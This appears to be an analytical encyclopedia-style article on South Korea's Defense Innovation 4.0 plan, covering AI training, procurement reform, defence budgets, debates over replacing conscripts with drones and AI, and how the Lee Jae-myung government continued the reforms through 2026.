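For task 12, the ministry planned courses tailored to different types of AI work. Under the 2022 policy plan, the military would train about 1,000 AI specialists in five years with help from civilian graduate schools. The ministry had also opened a pilot unit for soldiers' digital education in the 6th Division that July. That number of specialists is a plausible start for a force of half a million, but the military might find it harder to keep them than to train them, since private employers want the same skills.

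### Research, procurement and AI foundations

The military needed those specialists partly because it planned to take much of its technology from outside. Under task 13, the Ministry of National Defense would open defence research to companies, universities and research institutes, and let each service run its own projects. The research plan of May 2023 put South Korea's defence technology at 79 percent of the American level in 2021, ninth in the world. The figure had been 78 percent in 2008. The ministry wanted to reach 90 percent and sixth place by 2037, which meant gaining 11 points in sixteen years after gaining only one in the previous thirteen.

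Task 14 was meant to get new equipment to the troops sooner. The ministry would simplify requirements planning, shorten the verification and analysis that follow, and reorganise its fast-acquisition programme. In October 2022 the Defense Acquisition Program Administration, the state procurement agency, had set a goal of cutting weapon acquisition time from 12 years to 7, as Yang Nak-gyu reported in *DAPA*. The agency also wanted to demonstrate manned-unmanned teaming with AI within five years.

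Some of this soon became law. In May 2023 the Cabinet approved a fast track for applying private technology to weapons, to take effect in August. KED Global's *S.Korea to apply private advanced tech to military weapons in 5 years* (2023) predicted that it would cut the average time from 12 years to 7. That saving is plausible for existing commercial drones or software. A new submarine or fighter still needs years of design and testing, so the fast track seems unlikely to help as much there.

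AI needs a different kind of procurement reform, which the ministry covered in the research plan. Procurement officials normally set a weapon's required performance at the start and test the finished product against it, but a machine-learning system changes as developers train it on new data. The ministry therefore planned to allow repeated rounds of development, accept that performance would change ("mainly improve", in its words) and write separate test procedures for AI. Separate tests are essential because a system that improves on average can get worse at a particular job. The ministry also planned to budget for collecting data before a project began and to relax some security rules so that researchers could use the commercial internet.

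Task 15 was to provide the shared foundations, including computing power and a Defense AI Center in 2024. It opened that year within the state's Agency for Defense Development, according to *Force Development for Defense Data in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Bae, 2024). The ministry had budgeted 30 billion won for a cloud platform to manage its scattered AI and information systems, and 1 trillion won for a faster military network. It first planned to have the platform in 2024, but the 2023 research plan already put the date at 2025.

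The English page gives only a title for Task 16, a reorganisation for science and technology. In the research plan, the ministry proposed a new department to coordinate all defence research, together with specialist science units in the Joint Chiefs of Staff and each service.

### Deadlines and money

The ministry set its deadlines of 2027, 2032 and 2040 for broad groups of tasks. The English pages give a specific year for only two items, the Strategic Command and the Defense AI Center, both in 2024. They do not assign the other tasks to a period, so it is hard to tell whether a given project is late.

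The mid-term plan for 2023 to 2027 funded the first period. It set aside 331.4 trillion won, according to Yang Nak-gyu's *Focused Strengthening of the Korean 3-Axis System Over the Next 5 Years*. Of this, 107.4 trillion won was for improving defence capabilities, which mainly means developing and buying weapons, and the rest was for running the forces. The total covers the whole military, not only Defense Innovation 4.0.

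The plan assumed that defence spending would grow by about 6.8 percent a year, Naval News reported. But the 2023 budget grew by only 4.4 percent, to 57.0 trillion won. To reach the five-year total, spending would have to grow by roughly 7.5 percent in each of the remaining four years, a rate last exceeded in 2019. The weapons budget would have to grow even faster. It was 16.9 trillion won in 2023, so reaching its five-year total would require about 90 trillion over the next four years. That is an average of 22.6 trillion a year, a third more than in 2023.

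The Ministry of National Defense spent 5.15 trillion won on research in 2023, or 9.04 percent of the defence budget. The share had risen from 7 percent in 2019, and the ministry planned to raise it more slowly, to about 10 percent by 2027. It planned to spend about 30.5 trillion won on research over the five years.

The ministry put AI's share of defence research spending at about 2 percent and aimed to raise it to 5 percent in 2025 and 10 percent in 2030. The 2 percent share was roughly 100 billion won in 2023. If the research budget grew as planned, the 2025 target would come to about 300 billion won, only about half a percent of all defence spending. The forces would also pay for some AI through the weapons they bought.

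## Reception in South Korea and what later governments kept

Lee Heon-seung chaired the National Assembly's defence committee and belonged to Yoon's People Power Party. At the October 2022 seminar, before the ministry finished the plan, he said the military could not adopt advanced technology without continuous budget support, as Jang reported. The defence budget rose by a modest 4.4 percent the next year.

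Yang Uk saw the programme's continuity with Moon's policy as a strength, but in October 2022 he asked the government to set goals it could reach within Yoon's term, and to prove the direction right by reaching them. He also warned that AI and unmanned systems would not work without a reliable high-capacity network, and urged South Korea to move quickly towards the command system that the United States was building. The ministry partly met the first request by promising two new organisations for 2024, but it gave no date for the network.

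### Whether machines can replace soldiers

The ministry claimed that a force built around manned-unmanned teaming would "resolve" the manpower shortage. Cha Du-hyeogn (2024), in *건군 돼야 강군도 가능하다* ("A military must be healthy before it can be strong"), called the belief that advanced forces need far fewer people an illusion. He pointed out that the United States had about 1.4 million regular troops in the early 2000s and still has about 1.38 million. Britain and France cut their forces by around 20 percent, but he attributed that mostly to smaller budgets and a changed security environment.

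Cha argued that technology changes what soldiers do. Armoured units replaced the cavalry, but armies still needed people to crew and support the vehicles. Drones and combat robots likewise need operators, and their networks need even more people to run and protect them. He accepted that technology somewhat reduces the number of troops needed, but argued that each soldier's ability and morale matter more as equipment becomes more expensive and destructive. He was writing after the death of a young soldier whom a superior was suspected of mistreating, and he considered decent treatment in the barracks the starting point for any "AI science and technology" military.

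The American comparison is the weaker half of his argument, because the United States largely chose the size of its force, whereas South Korea will lose soldiers whatever it buys. His point about operators and networks is harder to rebut, because it suggests that a smaller force with more drones could run short of the people it needs.

Song (2026), in *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까* ("Will thirty times more drones mean fewer troops?"), noted that the American MQ-9 Reaper flies without anyone on board but still needs a basic crew of a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, as well as a control station, a satellite link and maintenance staff. The US Marine Corps created a battalion in June 2026 just to maintain large unmanned aircraft.

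Guard duty is the ministry's best example of technology replacing soldiers. About 22,000 soldiers guard the general outposts near the border. Ahn Gyu-back, defence minister since 2025, wants AI to detect intruders and mobile troops to respond, which would reduce the number of guards to about 6,000 by around 2040, according to Song (2026), in *병역자원 33만→12만* ("Conscription pool from 330,000 to 120,000"). That would save about 16,000 posts, minus those needed to maintain the sensors. But the ministry expects to lose about 100,000 active troops over the same period, so the plan would offset at most about a sixth of the loss.

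Yang Uk still supported teaming in 2025, but he had become much more critical of how the forces were carrying it out. He credited Ukraine's ability to resist a much larger Russian army to small units that used drones every day. North Korean troops had learned to fight with and against drones in Russia's Kursk region, where they suffered about 4,000 casualties. South Korean units could not use drones freely even at battalion level. Some suppliers passed off Chinese drones as Korean, he wrote, and requirements for secure communications had raised prices. Yang was comparing troops with combat experience to a peacetime army, so his comparison is weak evidence of which side has the better equipment. Still, two years after the ministry published the plan, ordinary battalions should have been able to practise with cheap drones.

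### Who decides what to develop

Defence scholars concentrated on procurement. Lee, Jung and colleagues made the sharpest criticism in *A Study on the Development of the Planning System* (2023), arguing that the services had too little say in the technology they would use in combat.

The problem they described starts when a service proposes a weapon. The proposal is unlikely to succeed unless the underlying technology is mature, but the procurement agency and two state research institutes decide which technologies to develop. A service's request has to compete with open proposals from companies, universities and laboratories, so a service could design a new way of fighting and then fail to get the technology for it. The services were also supposed to study new concepts before asking for a weapon, but had no clear budget for this.

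The existing fast-acquisition programme did not solve this either. It let the forces try out new civilian technology, but Lee and colleagues found that getting from a trial to equipment in service within two or three years was very hard in practice. They wanted each service to choose a share of the technology projects every year and to have its own laboratory, modelled on the US Army Research Laboratory.

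Two of the four researchers worked at the army's centre for future innovation, so they were partly arguing for more power for their employer. They also described the five areas of the September 2022 draft, not those of the final plan. The final plan and the fast track of May 2023 addressed some of their complaints. But the law gave the procurement agency control of the core technology budget, and Lee and colleagues thought a lasting solution would require changing that law.

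Park (2023), in *The Plans for Rapid Development of Advanced Weapons in Korea*, also argued that the military could not carry out Defense Innovation 4.0 effectively without reforming weapons research. Some of the proposed remedies were not new. For example, at the October 2022 seminar, a researcher proposed a science and technology strategy committee directly under the defence minister, much like the one planned under Moon.

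### Kim Kwan-jin and the political response

The Democratic Party and civic groups said little publicly about the March 2023 plan itself. One likely reason is that the plan did not need a new law, so the parties did not have to take a position in a vote. The Democratic Party would also have found it awkward to attack a shift to unmanned systems that began under its own president.

Kim Kwan-jin's appointment as vice chairman of the presidential committee in May 2023 attracted more attention, and the specialist outlet NK News wrote that it overshadowed the committee's launch. Kim had become defence minister in December 2010, just after the shelling of Yeonpyeong Island, and told troops to "shoot first, report later" if the North attacked again. According to Jung, an official in Yoon's office defended him as one of the most qualified people for the job, since he had also chaired the Joint Chiefs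 of Staff and served as national security adviser.

His critics could point to a criminal case that was still open when Yoon appointed him. Prosecutors had indicted him in 2018 for political meddling and abuse of authority in a case involving the military's Cyber Command. In October 2022 the Supreme Court (2022) overturned the guilty part of the verdict and sent it back to the Seoul High Court for a new hearing. The High Court convicted him again in August 2023, and Yoon pardoned him in February 2024.

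Kim's record supported the committee's emphasis on deterring North Korea, but it less obviously qualified him to reform software procurement. The case also made it harder to present the committee as nonpartisan.

Civic groups objected to Yoon's defence policy as a whole. In a joint statement published by the International Peace Bureau, *Presidential candidates must present plans for building peace through dialogue and trust* (2025), they accused him of raising defence spending while tax revenue fell short, and of increasing tension for political gain. The ministry had always argued that stronger forces would deter an attack. Better drones or faster procurement could not settle their disagreement about whether an arms build-up makes war less likely.

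### The dated promises

The ministry met both of its 2024 deadlines. The Defense AI Center opened in April with about 110 civilian and military staff, according to The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*. The defence and science ministers signed an agreement that day to cooperate on AI, semiconductors, space and cyberspace. The Strategic Command followed on 1 October. The opening dates alone do not show how much control the services gave up or how much of the centre's software reached the troops.

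The "legal and institutional basis" for defence AI had no deadline and took longer. Kim Soo-gwan's *Analysis of the current status of development of core technologies* (2023) described the AI centre as a step towards it. In October 2026 the ministry still aimed to have a defence AI law enacted by the end of the year, according to Financial News' *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화* (2026) ("Ministry steps up work on nuclear submarine law and talks with the US").

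South Korea's troop numbers fell from 500,000 to about 477,000 by the end of 2023, a shortfall that Yang compared to six army brigades. By August 2026 they had fallen to about 450,000, according to NewsTomato's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026) ("Phased troop cuts to 2040"). Yang had expected them to hold at around 470,000.

According to the same article, career soldiers made up 40 percent of the force. That works out to roughly 180,000 career soldiers and 270,000 conscripts, so both groups had shrunk since 2022. The loss of career soldiers is more worrying for a high-technology force because they stay long enough to master complicated equipment.

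### Reform after Yoon

Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the election that June and made Ahn Gyu-back defence minister.

Ahn kept the central argument of Yoon's plan. In the Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), he called AI "no longer optional" and linked it to the decline in troop numbers. The ministry planned an "AI combat staff" to assist commanders, much like the decision support in Yoon's plan.

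On 2 January 2026 the independent Defense Innovation Planning Office became the Defense Reform Planning Office and moved into the ministry's Planning and Coordination Office, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of National Defense Establishes Assistant Vice Minister to Oversee AI*. The ministry said the move would connect long-term reform more closely to budgets and unit plans. The new name brought back the word "reform", which Moon's government had used. The same reorganisation gave AI more status, with a new planning bureau and an assistant vice minister to oversee AI, weapons policy, information systems and logistics.

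| Subject | Under Yoon, 2022 to 2023 | Under Lee Jae-myung, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 20 | 257,000 in 2022, 230,000 in 2035, 130,000 in 2040 | 257,000 in 2022, 228,000 in 2035, 120,000 in 2043 |
| Active force in 2040 | Forecast of 350,000 to 365,000, no target | Proposed cut to about 350,000 |
| Career soldiers | A higher share | 63 percent by 2040 |
| Conscript service | 18 months | Proposed choice between a short term and a longer, technical one |
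| Border guards | Demonstrate and expand an unmanned system | About 6,000 instead of 22,000 |
| Drones | Trials in pilot units, then expansion | About thirty times the present strength by 2040 |
| Three-axis system | Strengthen | Keep and upgrade |

The biggest addition is a figure for the size of the force, which Yoon's ministry had left for later study. It is close to what the ministry forecast in 2022 if conscription stayed as it was, so Ahn is largely planning for a decline that he cannot prevent. With the civilians and part-time reservists he would add, total defence personnel would be about 500,000, down from 560,000. An official told NewsTomato that the ministry would cut troops in five-year stages because earlier reforms had cut them too abruptly.

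The main change is in how the forces would recruit. Yi (2026), in *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*, described a proposal to shorten ordinary service from 18 months to 10 and recruit more technical non-commissioned officers (NCOs), who would serve for 36 months. NewsTomato's *이 대통령 "선택적 모병제 통해 간부 중심 전환"* (2026) ("President Lee: selective enlistment for a career-centred force") reported that Lee repeated the offer of a choice of service in his Armed Forces Day speech on 1 October 2026.

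Yang had attacked the idea during the election campaign. He calculated that if most men chose 10 months, the forces would lose 120,000 troops and fall below 300,000 in the 2040s. If a share *p* of recruits serves 36 months and the rest serve 10, the average term is 10 + 26*p* months, which equals the present 18 months when *p* is about 0.31. Nearly a third of recruits would therefore have to choose 36 months to keep the force as large as it would be if everyone served 18.

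The target for career soldiers raises the same difficulty. If they made up 63 percent of a force of 350,000, there would be about 220,000 of them, some 40,000 more than in 2026. The military would have to recruit them from a much smaller generation. The ministry hopes to attract them with better housing and pay, including about 40 million won a year for the lowest-ranking NCOs by 2029.

Lee also had a political motive absent from Yoon's plan. When Ahn presented the reforms in August 2026, Lee complained that army officers had carried out the country's coups and that graduates of the army's academy still dominated the senior ranks. He told the ministry to speed up the merger of the three service academies, which he thought would make another coup less likely.

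Drones are the clearest case of continuity, though on a larger scale. The ministry plans to have more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030. In June 2026 it launched a joint drone headquarters and announced drone training for all 500,000 service members, according to *Korea overhauls UAV command structure, plans drone training for all soldiers* (Bahk, 2026). The active force was already smaller than 500,000. For 2026 the ministry budgeted 33 billion won and planned to supply 11,265 commercial training drones, about one for every forty active troops. This begins to address Yang's complaint about access. But the ministry has not published how many drones it has now, so outsiders cannot check the thirtyfold target.

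Ahn's ministry was drawing up the new basic plan in September 2026. The Defense Reform Committee still had to review it, and Lee had to approve it. In a demonstration at Yangpyeong, east of Seoul, on 14 October, the army sent a drone, an unmanned vehicle and four-legged robots through a smoke screen ahead of its soldiers. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) described the demonstration as a glimpse of tactics in 2040, the year Yoon's ministry had also set for its long-term tasks.
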